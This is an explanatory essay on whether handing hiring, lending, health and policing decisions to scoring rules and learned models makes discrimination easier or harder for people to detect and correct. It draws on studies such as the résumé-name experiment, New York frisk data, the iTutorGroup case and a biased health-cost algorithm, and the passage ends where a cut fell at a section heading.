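# Does delegating decisions to AI systems increase or decrease human oversight capacity?

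## What oversight of a decision requires, and how well it works when people decide

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people check and correct what a computer system decides about someone, such as whether that person gets a job interview, a loan or a welfare payment. Employers, banks and public agencies have used such systems for decades. Early systems added up points using a written formula, while the newest process a whole application and produce an answer in prose. People disagree about whether handing decisions to these systems makes oversight easier or harder. The answer depends partly on how well anyone could oversee the same decisions when people made them.

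In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a job as an office administrator, and the company rejects her before the interview stage. She suspects her race was a factor, and a compliance officer agrees to investigate. The officer needs to know what was in her file when the company decided, and what counted against her. It would also help to know whether applicants with similar files got through, and whether what counted against her is relevant to the job. If the officer finds a problem, they also need the means to reopen her application and to fix the practice before it affects the next applicant.

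Oversight capacity here means the ability of the people responsible for a decision to find out what it was and what it was based on, judge whether it was acceptable, and change it. People can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a company may have a complete log of a decision that nobody has the authority to reverse, and a director who can reverse any decision may not know why the staff made it. Delegating decisions to a machine could therefore easily increase one of the three abilities and reduce another.

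### Four kinds of machine decider

The simplest machine decider is a scoring rule, a fixed, written formula or set of conditions that turns facts about a case into a score or decision. For example, a hiring rule might be "two points for each year of experience, five for a diploma, interview anyone above twelve." Anyone with the rule and the applicant's file can work out the result by hand.

A learned model does the same job, but an algorithm fits the formula to data instead of a person writing it. The company supplies records of past employees and their performance, and the algorithm looks for the combination of facts that best predicts performance. The resulting formula may contain thousands of numbers that nobody chose individually.

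A language model is trained on large amounts of text, takes instructions and a case in ordinary language, and answers in text. An employer can paste in a job advertisement and a résumé and ask whether the applicant should get an interview. The criteria then come partly from the employer's instructions and partly from whatever the model learned in training.

An agent is a language model that uses tools and acts on other systems over many steps, with little human direction. It might search for candidates, open their files, score them, write to some and book interviews. The decision to reject the woman may then be spread across a dozen smaller ones.

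### Two meanings of discrimination

Judging a decision requires a standard, and American discrimination law provides two for decisions like hiring. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not mention the trait disadvantages a protected group without justification.

The second idea comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. From 1955 the company had required employees to have a high school diploma for promotion, which sharply reduced the number of Black employees who could qualify. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, whatever the company's motives. The definition includes the word "unjustified" because a gap between groups is not enough by itself. The company would have had a defence if the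 diploma had predicted good work.

The distinction matters a great deal once machines decide. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, point out that the models now common in lending, medicine and criminal justice rarely take race as an input. An auditor who looks for disparate treatment in such a model will therefore usually find, correctly, that race did not enter the decision directly. But that audit doesn't show whether the model disadvantages one group without good reason.

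The legal standing of disparate impact is unsettled. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), an executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. In June 2026 a Justice Department opinion challenged the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. According to Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion does not change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The concept is useful to an overseer however the courts rule, because it amounts to asking whether similarly qualified people got similar decisions.

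### Asking the person who decided

If a human manager rejected the applicant, the obvious way to find out why is to ask him. He might lie, which legal systems have rules to deal with. He might also answer honestly but be mistaken about his own reasons, which is a more awkward problem.

The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly whether position had affected them, nearly everyone denied it.

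In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later answered prompts such as one to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide"), from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had named Tide, students said that it was well known or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all could still recite them.

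A third study resembles a job interview. Students watched a college teacher with a European accent answer questions, either warmly or coldly. His accent and appearance were the same in both versions, but students who saw the warm one mostly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while those who saw the cold one mostly found them irritating. The students who disliked him insisted that his accent and mannerisms had put them off, when in fact their dislike of him had made those traits seem irritating. A manager who rejects someone for "poor communication" after an interview could be making the same mistake without realizing it.

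Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their decisions by consulting a theory of what would plausibly influence a person in that situation, rather than by remembering the decision. Their best support for this is an experiment in which 152 students read a harrowing passage from a novel, with certain descriptions cut from some students' copies. The cuts made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional effect. Yet students who had read the descriptions said they had heightened the effect, and students who had not read them predicted almost exactly the same heightening. The students who had read the descriptions knew no more about their effect than the students who were guessing. On this account, a stated reason is right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, and a conscientious manager would seldom find it plausible that he was biased.

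Nisbett and Wilson list several limits to their evidence. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The hidden influence may have been only one of several causes, so the reasons people gave could also have been true. The studies also do not show that people could never report accurately, for instance if they were trained and then interrupted while deciding. Hurlburt's *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (1990) treats Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of how polarised the field had become over introspection. Ericsson and Simon mainly defended what people say aloud while still working on a task, which is of little help to a compliance officer who asks about one résumé among many weeks after the decision.

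### Matched résumés

Researchers who want to know what moves employers have mostly stopped asking them. They change one fact and watch what happens.

The best-known example is a field experiment by two economists, Bertrand and Mullainathan, published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, usually two stronger and two weaker ones per advertisement. They picked one résumé of each strength at random and gave it a name common among Black Americans and rare among white Americans. The others got names with the opposite pattern. Because of this random assignment, a difference in responses could only come from the names.

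Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase that could easily have been chance. The gap was no smaller among employers who described themselves as equal opportunity employers, so an overseer can learn very little about an employer's decisions from its stated policy.

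This experiment is very strong evidence of a pattern across employers. It measures callbacks rather than job offers or wages, covers one channel for finding work, and uses distinctive names as a proxy for race, but none of these limits explains the gap in callbacks. It is much weaker evidence about whether the rejected office administrator was discriminated against. About 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. Employers favoured the white-sounding names in 8.4% of cases and the Black-sounding names in 3.5%, but with at most four résumés per advertisement, nobody can tell which of those employers were biased and which simply liked one résumé better. An overseer inside one company would have to send its managers many fake applications, and still could not be certain whether bias affected the real application that prompted the inquiry.

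### Two million police stops

The alternative is to study real decisions after the fact, but then it is hard to choose whom to compare with whom. Jung and colleagues worked on this problem using records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. An officer who believes that a stopped person is carrying a weapon may frisk them by patting down their outer clothing. The purpose of a frisk is clear and its result is easy to check. Only 1.7% of frisks turned up a weapon.

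Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. That raw gap of 13 to 14 percentage points is weak evidence of discrimination, because officers might have had legitimate reasons to frisk one group more often. Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias, which occurs when a comparison leaves out something relevant that differs between the groups.

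The usual remedy is to adjust for everything on record by comparing people with the same recorded age, location, suspected crime, behaviour and so on. This shrinks the gap to 3 or 4 points. It is a reasonable way to look for disparate treatment, because it tests whether race made a difference beyond the recorded reasons. But it works badly as a test for disparate impact, and a version of the *Griggs* case with invented numbers shows why.

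Suppose a company promotes every employee with a diploma and nobody else, although the diploma has no bearing on how well anyone works. If 80 of 100 white employees and 40 of 100 Black employees have one, the raw gap in promotions is 40 percentage points. An analyst who adjusts for the diploma finds no gap, because Black and white employees with the same diploma status are promoted at the same rate. The analyst then reports no problem, having adjusted for the cause of the gap. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named this included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the same research, gives redlining as an example where the motive was also discriminatory. Lenders refused mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, and an analyst who adjusted for neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

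The proposed way out, risk-adjusted regression, adjusts for one thing only, namely how far the facts of the case justified the decision. Let *W* = 1 if a stopped person is carrying a weapon, and let *X* stand for what the officer knows before deciding whether to frisk. The person's risk is then

*R* = Pr(*W* = 1 | *X*),

the probability of a weapon given those facts. With *A* = 1 for a frisk and *C* for race, the disparity for group *j* is the average, over everyone stopped, of

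Pr(*A* = 1 | *C* = *j*, *R*) − Pr(*A* = 1 | *C* = white, *R*).

This measure is the difference in frisk rates between people of different races who were equally likely to be armed. It takes a recorded fact into account only to the extent that the fact helps predict whether someone is armed. The diploma in the invented example would not help predict this, so it would be ignored and the 40-point difference would reappear.

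To estimate risk, Jung and colleagues fitted a model to the frisks of 2008 and 2009 and applied it to the 1.2 million stops of 2010 and 2011. Officers were about 15 points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white pedestrians of equal risk. This gap is larger than the raw one because the white people whom officers stopped were, on average, more likely to have a weapon, yet officers frisked them less. Full adjustment had hidden most of the gap because it accepted reasons such as "furtive movements" as justification for a frisk. Officers recorded such reasons more often for some groups than for others, and the reasons were weak predictors of whether someone was armed.

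The 15-point gap depends on risk estimates that must be somewhat wrong, because officers see things that never reach the records and nobody knows what the people they did not frisk were carrying. Jung and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by deleting 20 important items from the data, re-estimating everyone's risk and measuring how much the estimates changed. The finding seems robust, though the exact figure is uncertain. With errors of that size, the true gap would still be at least 7.5 points, about twice what full adjustment shows.

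An overseer could also use it to see how the practice might change. Officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If they had frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have found almost as many weapons while frisking far fewer people, and far fewer Black and Hispanic people in particular.

### What the form contributed

Thousands of officers made these decisions on the street, without any machine. Their reasoning was as closed to inspection as any hiring manager's, but an outsider could still audit the decisions years later because officers had to complete a standard form, the UF-250, after every stop. The form recorded the time and place, the person's age, sex and race, and the suspected crime, and had boxes for the reasons and circumstances. Given what Nisbett and Wilson found, the boxes may well be poor evidence of what moved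 the officer. The risk-adjusted comparison can tolerate some of that, since it gives no weight to a box that doesn't help predict weapons.

Hiring rarely leaves comparable evidence. The manager who rejected the office administrator probably didn't fill in a form, and because the applicant never did the job, there is no outcome to check the decision against, as there is when a search does or doesn't find a weapon. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a measurable outcome, detailed records and data on race, and that for some decisions, such as college admissions, it is unclear what the outcome would be.

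When a company replaces a manager who kept no notes with software that logs every case, part of the improvement comes from keeping records, which the manager could have done on a form. A fair test of automation therefore compares the software with a person who was also required to keep records. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, but only if rules force institutions to store the data and the model. Such rules can also be withdrawn. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to propose ending the workforce demographic reports it had required of employers for decades, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*.

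No form lets a reviewer rerun a person's decision with one fact changed. Nobody can send an officer back to the same corner to meet the same pedestrian with a different skin colour, or have the manager read the administrator's résumé for the first time again under another name. Kim and Eisler note in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that a manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on fatigue, mood or the order in which they arrive, and that nobody can isolate a human thought process and run it again.

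## Why a written rule can make discrimination easier to prove

Anyone who can submit a case to a piece of software can submit it again with one fact changed. A woman over 55 did this in early 2020, when she applied to iTutorGroup, which was recruiting tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. She gave her real date of birth, and the software rejected her immediately. About a day later, according to HR Dive, she applied again, changing only her date of birth to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview.

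She went to the EEOC, which sued in May 2022. According to the consent decree that ended the case, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 2023), the agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women over 55 and men over 60, and that more than 200 other qualified applicants in the United States had been turned down because of their age.

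If so, the software was a scoring rule with two conditions, and a single pair of applications came close to exposing it. The matched-résumé experiment needed thousands of applications and still could not identify which employers were biased. A fixed rule, unlike a manager, always gives the same answer to the same file. If changing one fact changes the answer, that fact made the difference, unless somebody altered the software in between. But one pair could not show the exact age limits, that they differed for men and women, or how many other people the rule had rejected. Finding that out would take many more test applications or the company's own records.

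No court tested the allegation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* shows that the parties planned to address whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors before turning to the rejected applications. They settled in August 2023, before reaching the second issue. The company agreed to pay $365,000 while denying the allegations, and the judge approved the decree without making findings of fact. The case is good evidence that an outsider can detect a crude rule in a day, but weaker evidence of exactly what the rule was.

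### The screener and the trainer

An age limit is about the easiest thing to find this way, because changing one fact changes the answer. A learned model weighs many facts together, and nobody may be able to explain how. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that an overseer can still learn more about such a model than about a manager. Their argument depends on distinguishing two programs that people usually treat as one.

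The screener takes an applicant's details and returns a score, such as predicted sales. The trainer is the procedure that produced the screener from records of past cases. To build a screener, a company assembles a dataset like a spreadsheet, with a row for each past employee. It chooses which column to predict and which others the trainer may use, then runs the trainer to find the combination that predicts best. Finally, it tests the result on rows it had set aside, because a formula can fit old data by luck.

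Kleinberg and colleagues accept the usual complaint that such systems are opaque, and go further by arguing that it is mathematically impossible, in general, to tell what a program will do by reading its code. Simple programs can be an exception, since anyone can work out a three-line hiring rule by hand. But a court doesn't need to read the code to decide whether discrimination explains a gap, such as one between the rates at which a company hires men and women. Investigators can examine the data that went into the trainer and run test cases through the screener.

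The compliance officer looking into the office administrator's rejection could resubmit her file with a diploma added, or with a different postcode. The officer could also run every applicant from the past year through the system and compare acceptance rates between groups. If the company interviews only the twenty highest scorers, a higher score gets her an interview only if it puts her in the top twenty, so the officer also needs the other applicants' files.

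Kleinberg and colleagues imagine how this might change a trial. A real estate company has hired fewer women than men. A rejected woman points out that she has more schooling than the men it hired, and the company answers that it cares more about work experience. Her lawyers suspect that the company came up with this reason after rejecting her, but the managers reveal nothing when they testify, and the case stalls.

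Now suppose the company had used a learned model and kept it. Experts test the screener and find that it treats otherwise similar men and women alike, so there is no disparate treatment. They also find that the company told the trainer to predict sales in an employee's first year, which disadvantages women. Predicting sales over the first two years would avoid this and hardly change the company's total sales. The company now has to defend a specific decision that it would probably never have had to state if managers had done the hiring.

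*Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper, attributes the advantage to this specificity. A manager can say that he hires "good workers" without defining the term, but a training algorithm can't run until somebody has chosen which column of the data it should predict.

### Where people make the choices

On this account, human choices can introduce discrimination into a learned model in three places, and each leaves something an investigator can inspect.

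The choice of outcome is probably the most important. A data-entry firm might measure its staff by the amount of data they enter or by their hours at the office, and measuring hours could count against women with more to do at home. A police force that trains its model to predict arrests will get recruits who are good at making arrests, and may miss those who are good at winning a neighbourhood's trust. Problems are especially likely when the outcome is somebody's opinion. A model that predicts whom the company's managers would have hired will reproduce whatever biases those managers had. Even an objective measure such as sales can reflect customers' prejudice. If customers prefer to buy from white salespeople, a model that predicts sales will tend to favour white applicants.

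The next choice is which facts the trainer may use. An employer might look up the national rankings of four-year colleges, which white applicants attend at higher rates, but not bother to look up those of two-year colleges. Collecting too little can also do harm. If a company records which high school people attended but not how well they did there, the model cannot identify a student who excelled at a bad school.

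The last is the training procedure, which here includes the choice of past cases. A company could train a screener crudely, so that it predicts poorly for some groups. It could also use a misleading history. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an employer who deliberately hires the weakest minority applicants for a while, so that the records will show minority workers performing badly. A less obvious example is a manager who feels threatened by capable women and hires women only if they interviewed poorly. The dataset leaves out the interviews, so it shows only that women with good résumés did worse than men with equally good ones. A screener trained on it will score later female applicants lower.

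Once people have settled these things, the training process produces the screener mechanically and adds no bias of its own, unless someone tampers with it. An engineer could, for example, add a hidden line that lowers every woman's score. Kleinberg and colleagues note that an outsider with the same data, inputs and outcome can check for this by running the training again. If the outsider's screener predicts clearly better than the company's, the company either did the job badly or tampered with it. Investigators can also make up a dataset in which Black workers are more productive and see whether the trainer still produces a screener that prefers white applicants.

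Running the training again reveals tampering only if it made the screener less accurate. Two screeners can predict equally well even though one ranks women lower, and a company could choose that one without leaving any error for the outsider to correct. The outsider might still find the fairer version and ask why the company didn't use it, but that would raise a question of disparate impact rather than prove tampering.

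### Splitting up a 20-point gap

In an appendix, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the gap a model produces between two groups can be fully divided into the contributions of these choices and any difference that existed beforehand. The following example uses invented numbers.

A company uses a model to score applicants from 0 to 100 and interviews the highest scorers. White applicants average 60 and Black applicants average 40, a gap of 20 points. The model predicts the ratings that managers gave past employees after a year. Its inputs include the school each applicant attended but not their grades, and its developers trained it hastily on an unbalanced sample of employees. An auditor now fixes these problems one at a time.

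| What the auditor does | Gap afterwards | Drop | Source of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | | |
| Retrains the model properly on a better sample | 18 | 2 | Training procedure |
| Adds grades and other missing facts | 13 | 5 | Choice of predictors |
| Replaces managers' ratings with a true measure of work done | 5 | 8 | Choice of outcome |

The algebra behind this is short. Let *f* be each applicant's true productivity and *g* the outcome the company chose to predict. Let *h* be the best possible prediction of *g* from the facts the company recorded, and *t* the score that the trained model gives. Write Δ for the average among white applicants minus the average among Black applicants. Then

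Δ(*t*) = Δ(*f*) + [Δ(*g*) − Δ(*f*)] + [Δ(*h*) − Δ(*g*)] + [Δ(*t*) − Δ(*h*)],

or, with the numbers above, 20 = 5 + 8 + 5 + 2. Everything on the right cancels except Δ(*t*), so the equation holds for any model at all. A bracket can also be negative, for example when the chosen outcome flatters the disadvantaged group and hides part of a real difference.

The equation is true by construction, so the pieces always add up, but that doesn't mean anyone can measure them. The auditor can calculate the 20 from the company's files and estimate the 18 by retraining. The 13 is harder because it requires knowing how managers would have rated people the company never hired. The 5 requires a true measure of productivity, which nobody has. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a model's designer has no access to it. In a real dispute, each side would propose its own substitute for that measure and get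 a different answer.

Kleinberg and colleagues call the remaining 5 points structural disadvantage. This is the average difference in how well the two groups would do the job, and it might come from worse schools, poorer neighbourhoods or other circumstances before anyone applied. It is not evidence of a difference in innate ability. In principle, the company would have a decent defence for this part of the gap because it reflects performance at work.

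The company may still have contributed to the 5 points. Suppose Black employees do less well there because their colleagues are hostile to them. Their measured performance really is lower, so the 5 points include the effect of that hostility along with the effects of bad schools. The trainer can predict how people will do in the workplace as it is, but not how they would do in a less hostile one. To separate the effects of hostility from those of bad schools, the auditor would need records from other employers.

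The order of the steps also matters. Suppose that grades predict how well people work much better than they predict how managers rate them. If the auditor replaces the outcome before adding the grades, the gap might go from 18 to 12 and then from 12 to 5. The choice of outcome then accounts for 6 points instead of 8, and the missing facts for 7 instead of 5. The total is still 15, and both versions are arithmetically correct. A company that could plausibly say it never had access to anyone's grades would prefer this order, while the applicants' lawyers would prefer the original one. The appendix uses one fixed order, which is convenient but has no special legal authority. An auditor could report the results for several orders, or average them, as long as everyone understands that the average is a convention.

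The equation also deals with average scores, while the law usually starts with who was hired. If many applicants score close to the cutoff, a small gap in scores can become a large gap in hiring. The auditor could do the same subtraction with hiring rates by working out who would have made the list at each step, but the shares might be quite different.

Even a clean breakdown doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing the company's choices with sensible benchmarks, such as the other outcomes it already had data on, the facts that similar employers collect, and the full pool of past applicants. An odd choice would be suggestive evidence of disparate treatment, or might require the company to justify a disparate impact. If the company claims it chose punctuality as the outcome because it values punctuality above everything else, its own records of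 years of performance reviews and promotions can show otherwise.

Suppose one model would select workers who are 1% more productive than another model's choices, but 10% fewer of them would belong to minorities. The figures show the trade-off, but somebody still has to decide whether the 1% gain justifies selecting fewer minority workers. With a human manager, the question would rarely come up in that form because nobody would have the numbers.

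### A health score that predicted spending

The best-known real example of a badly chosen outcome comes from medicine. Many American health systems buy software that identifies patients with complex needs so that they can be offered extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Mullainathan wrote in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019) that such software had affected roughly 100 million people. He also worked on the health study, the matched-résumé experiment, and the argument about screeners and trainers.

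The researchers took Black and white patients whom the software had given the same risk score and used their medical records to compare how ill they were. If the score had measured need equally well for everyone, patients with equal scores should have been about equally ill. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The cause was the designers' choice to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for illness. That choice is understandable, since sick people cost more to treat and every health system has billing data. But because access to care is unequal, the system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A model that predicted spending accurately therefore understated how much help Black patients needed. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients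 selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This case fits the decomposition unusually well because nearly all the trouble lies between Δ(*f*), here illness, and Δ(*g*), here cost. Several kinds of audit would have missed it. Changing a patient's recorded race and rerunning the score finds nothing if race is not an input. As Jung and colleagues argue, a test for the effect of race can miss bias in decisions that are formally "race-blind". Retraining the model on the same outcome would have produced much the same model. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would also have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. To find the problem, someone had to ask whether the score was predicting the right thing and then compare it with a separate measure of illness.

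According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. To fix it, they worked together to try a new outcome that combined predicted cost with predicted health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions a patient would have to manage. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 86%. That figure is separate from the rise to 46.5%, which describes what would happen if the disparity disappeared altogether.

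*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not hold everywhere else. The manufacturer's check on millions of other patients suggests that the problem is not peculiar to that centre, though the size of the effect could well vary from place to place.

### Is a biased program easier to fix than a biased person?

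Mullainathan concluded from his two studies that discrimination is easier to detect and correct in software than in people. For the résumé experiment, he and Bertrand had to scrape job advertisements every day, fax out invented applications, set up telephone numbers with voicemail and wait for months. For the health study, the researchers mainly had to check what the software would do with each of a great many patients, which he described as technical and rote. Training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. The researchers already had a working prototype of fairer health software, however, and many health systems accepted their offer of free help with building one.

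Mullainathan is mostly right about the health software. One model made a very large number of decisions, so a single mistake had affected all of them and a single change could improve them. Health systems already held data on a better outcome to predict. The manufacturer cooperated, and Mullainathan and his colleagues concluded that it had never meant to produce biased results. But by the measure they reported, the new version didn't remove all of the disparity, and it did nothing about the unequal access to care that had distorted the spending figures. Mullainathan himself says that a society's biases are no easier to fix than a person's.

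His comparison of how the two biases were detected is less evenly matched. A study of thousands of employers is bound to take more work than a study of one product whose records the researchers have. Researchers can also examine human decisions without stealth when those decisions leave good records, as they did with the New York police stops. And although the product's bias was easy to detect, it wasn't detected early. The manufacturer had the data to find the problem, but it took outside academics to look. The patients could hardly have found it, because each would have needed to know other people's scores and how ill those people were.

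iTutorGroup gives the claim mixed support. As a programming task, removing an age limit takes minutes. Getting the company to accept that it had to took from the rejections of March and April 2020 until September 2023, by which time it had stopped hiring tutors in the United States altogether. The remedies in the decree are mostly aimed at people. If the company ever resumes hiring there, it must adopt anti-discrimination policies, put managers and recruiters through four hours of training, invite the rejected applicants to apply again and interview those who do. If the EEOC was right, somebody had chosen those age limits deliberately, and deleting them would leave that person in place with the same preferences.

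The decree also bans the company from asking for an applicant's date of birth before making an offer, except to check that the applicant is over 18. This rule is sensible, but it would remove from the application the detail that the original applicant changed. A later system could infer age from graduation year, and an applicant would then have to guess which detail to change to test the system.

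Hiding a protected trait from a learned model can make its decisions less fair. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions with survey records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended four-year colleges. They held the academic standard constant, so that 14% of each admitted class would go on to earn a college GPA below 2.75 (roughly a B minus). Black students made up 7% of the class when the model had no information about race and 19% when it used race. High school results predicted college results differently for the two groups, but the model without race had to apply the same relationship to everyone, so it ranked some strong Black applicants far too low.

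In that example, the best technical fix is to give the model data on race, which is what an investigator of disparate treatment would look for. Kleinberg and colleagues thought in 2019 that courts would be very uncomfortable with this, and the Supreme Court has since ruled against race-conscious college admissions, so the law may not allow a change that is easy to make to a program.

Some critics reject the comparison. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described a split between people who want to repair biased systems and people who think AI should have no part in some high-stakes decisions. Evidence that a system can be repaired does little to persuade the second group. They have a point about oversight, because people can't repair a model unless somebody knows what it should have predicted. Counting chronic conditions was an obvious improvement to the health score, but it is much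 less obvious what a model should predict when it ranks applicants for a job with no clear measure of success.

### The conditions

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument applies only to decisions that an institution makes many times, so that the trainer has enough past cases to learn from, and only when circumstances are stable enough for the past to be a guide. Hiring and lending usually meet these conditions, but predicting the winner of a presidential election does not. People who repeat the argument's conclusion sometimes leave the conditions out.

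Investigators also need access to stored, fixed versions of the trainer, the screener and the training data. Search engines and online advertising systems often don't have these, because new data keeps arriving and the trainer keeps producing new screeners. Unless the company saves snapshots, nobody can reconstruct the version that made a particular decision. Kleinberg and colleagues thought the cost of compulsory storage was tolerable, since financial firms already had to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Mullainathan also called for a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to do the investigating, and wrote in 2019 that the United States had no such regulation.

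Public agencies can have a particular problem here because they often buy their models from private firms that want to keep the workings secret. Updates cost money, so an agency may keep using a model trained on data from years ago. The model is fixed, but the agency may have neither the training data nor the right to show it to anyone.

Someone must also have specified the outcome. The learned models that Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind meet this condition automatically, since training requires a target. The condition matters because most of what their method can uncover starts from that target. The real estate company had to defend its choice of first-year sales, and the makers of the health score had to reconsider their choice of cost, because each had written the choice down.

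They warned that without safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. A company could choose an outcome because it disadvantages women, or build up a misleading record of minority workers, and then present the result as what the data showed. If a manager rejects the office administrator, her lawyers can at least question him under oath and look for colleagues who overheard him. If a model rejects her and the company then replaces it without keeping a copy, the managers can truthfully say they didn't make the decision, and the compliance officer can't rerun the model to check it.

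## What is lost when the rule is learned from data and nobody can read it

Suppose the company did keep a copy of its model, and the compliance officer can run the office administrator's file through it as often as they like. The officer still can't read the model the way anyone could read "two points for each year of experience". In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons a system may be opaque. The company may keep it secret, the people examining it may lack the training to understand it, or the model may combine so many facts in such complicated ways that even its engineers can't follow how it reaches a score.

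A system can have one of these problems without the others. Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts whether police will arrest someone again after their release. Outsiders can't read its scoring rule because it is a trade secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that experts designed the rule by hand rather than training it on data, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it.

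Kleinberg and colleagues argued that investigators can test a model instead of reading it. Testing deals well with complexity, because the tester doesn't need to know how the model combines the facts. It helps a little with lack of training, since a judge can understand a test result without understanding code, but someone with statistical skills still has to design the tests. It doesn't help with secrecy, because investigators can't test a model if its owner won't let them run it.

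Tests of a complex model cover only the cases somebody thinks to try. Suppose a credit model uses 500 facts about each applicant. Changing them one at a time takes 500 runs, and changing every possible pair takes about 125,000, which a computer can easily manage. But even if each fact had only two possible values, the number of possible applicants would have 151 digits. A loan officer can learn a lot about one file this way, but can't check that the model never does anything strange to anybody, as they could by reading a three-line scoring rule.

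### Rebuilding a deleted field

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that deleting race from the data, an approach it calls "fairness through unawareness," fails to prevent racial discrimination because other facts carry the same information. Similarly, a name on a résumé or a browsing history can reveal someone's gender.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a model on twenty years of loans with no record of anyone's skin colour. People from a certain postcode often failed to repay, so the model marks down later applicants who live there. If most of those applicants belong to one ethnic group, the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. The model doesn't need any concept of ethnicity, because training keeps whatever combination of facts reduces the model's errors. If past defaults differed between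 groups for any reason, facts that carry information about group membership will reduce those errors.

Deleting the postcode as well may not help. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper on finding proxies, distinguishes a simple proxy, a single revealing fact, from a complex one, a set of facts that are revealing together. Imagine a town where half the Black residents and half the white residents live north of the river, and the rest live south of it. Black residents use the credit union if they live in the north and the savings bank if they live in the south, while white residents do the opposite, so half of each group uses each bank. Neither fact alone gives any clue to a person's race, but the two together identify everyone's. An auditor who checked the fields one at a time would approve both.

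Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, tested whether people's gender could be predicted from the other facts in a Taiwanese dataset on credit default. Their model had an AUC of 0.65, meaning that, given a random man and a random woman, it would correctly tell which was which 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Marital status, age and credit limit were strong proxies. This is a fairly modest leak, and it shows that information about gender was available to a credit model, not how much the model would use it.

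*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gives more direct evidence from inside a language model that judged loan applicants. An indirect cue to race, such as the college an applicant had attended, activated the same layers of the model as an explicit mention of race.

A lender that deleted every proxy might have little information left to work with because, as the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst observed, facts that are relevant to a sensible decision often reveal group membership too. Income is probably an example. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) considers measuring the "proxy power" of a whole model instead, so that a regulator could identify the less discriminatory of two models. It warns that the most intuitive way to do this, adding up the contributions of separate variables, can give the wrong answer.

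Removing race from a model's inputs can also make the model less fair, as it did in the college admissions simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues add that if teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, a model that doesn't use race can't adjust for this.

Deleting race from the model's inputs mainly prevents the compliance officer from rerunning a file with a different race to see whether the decision changes. The officer has to compare outcomes between racial groups instead, which requires records of applicants' race. The company should therefore keep those records for auditors even if it never gives them to the model.

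### Which fact was to blame?

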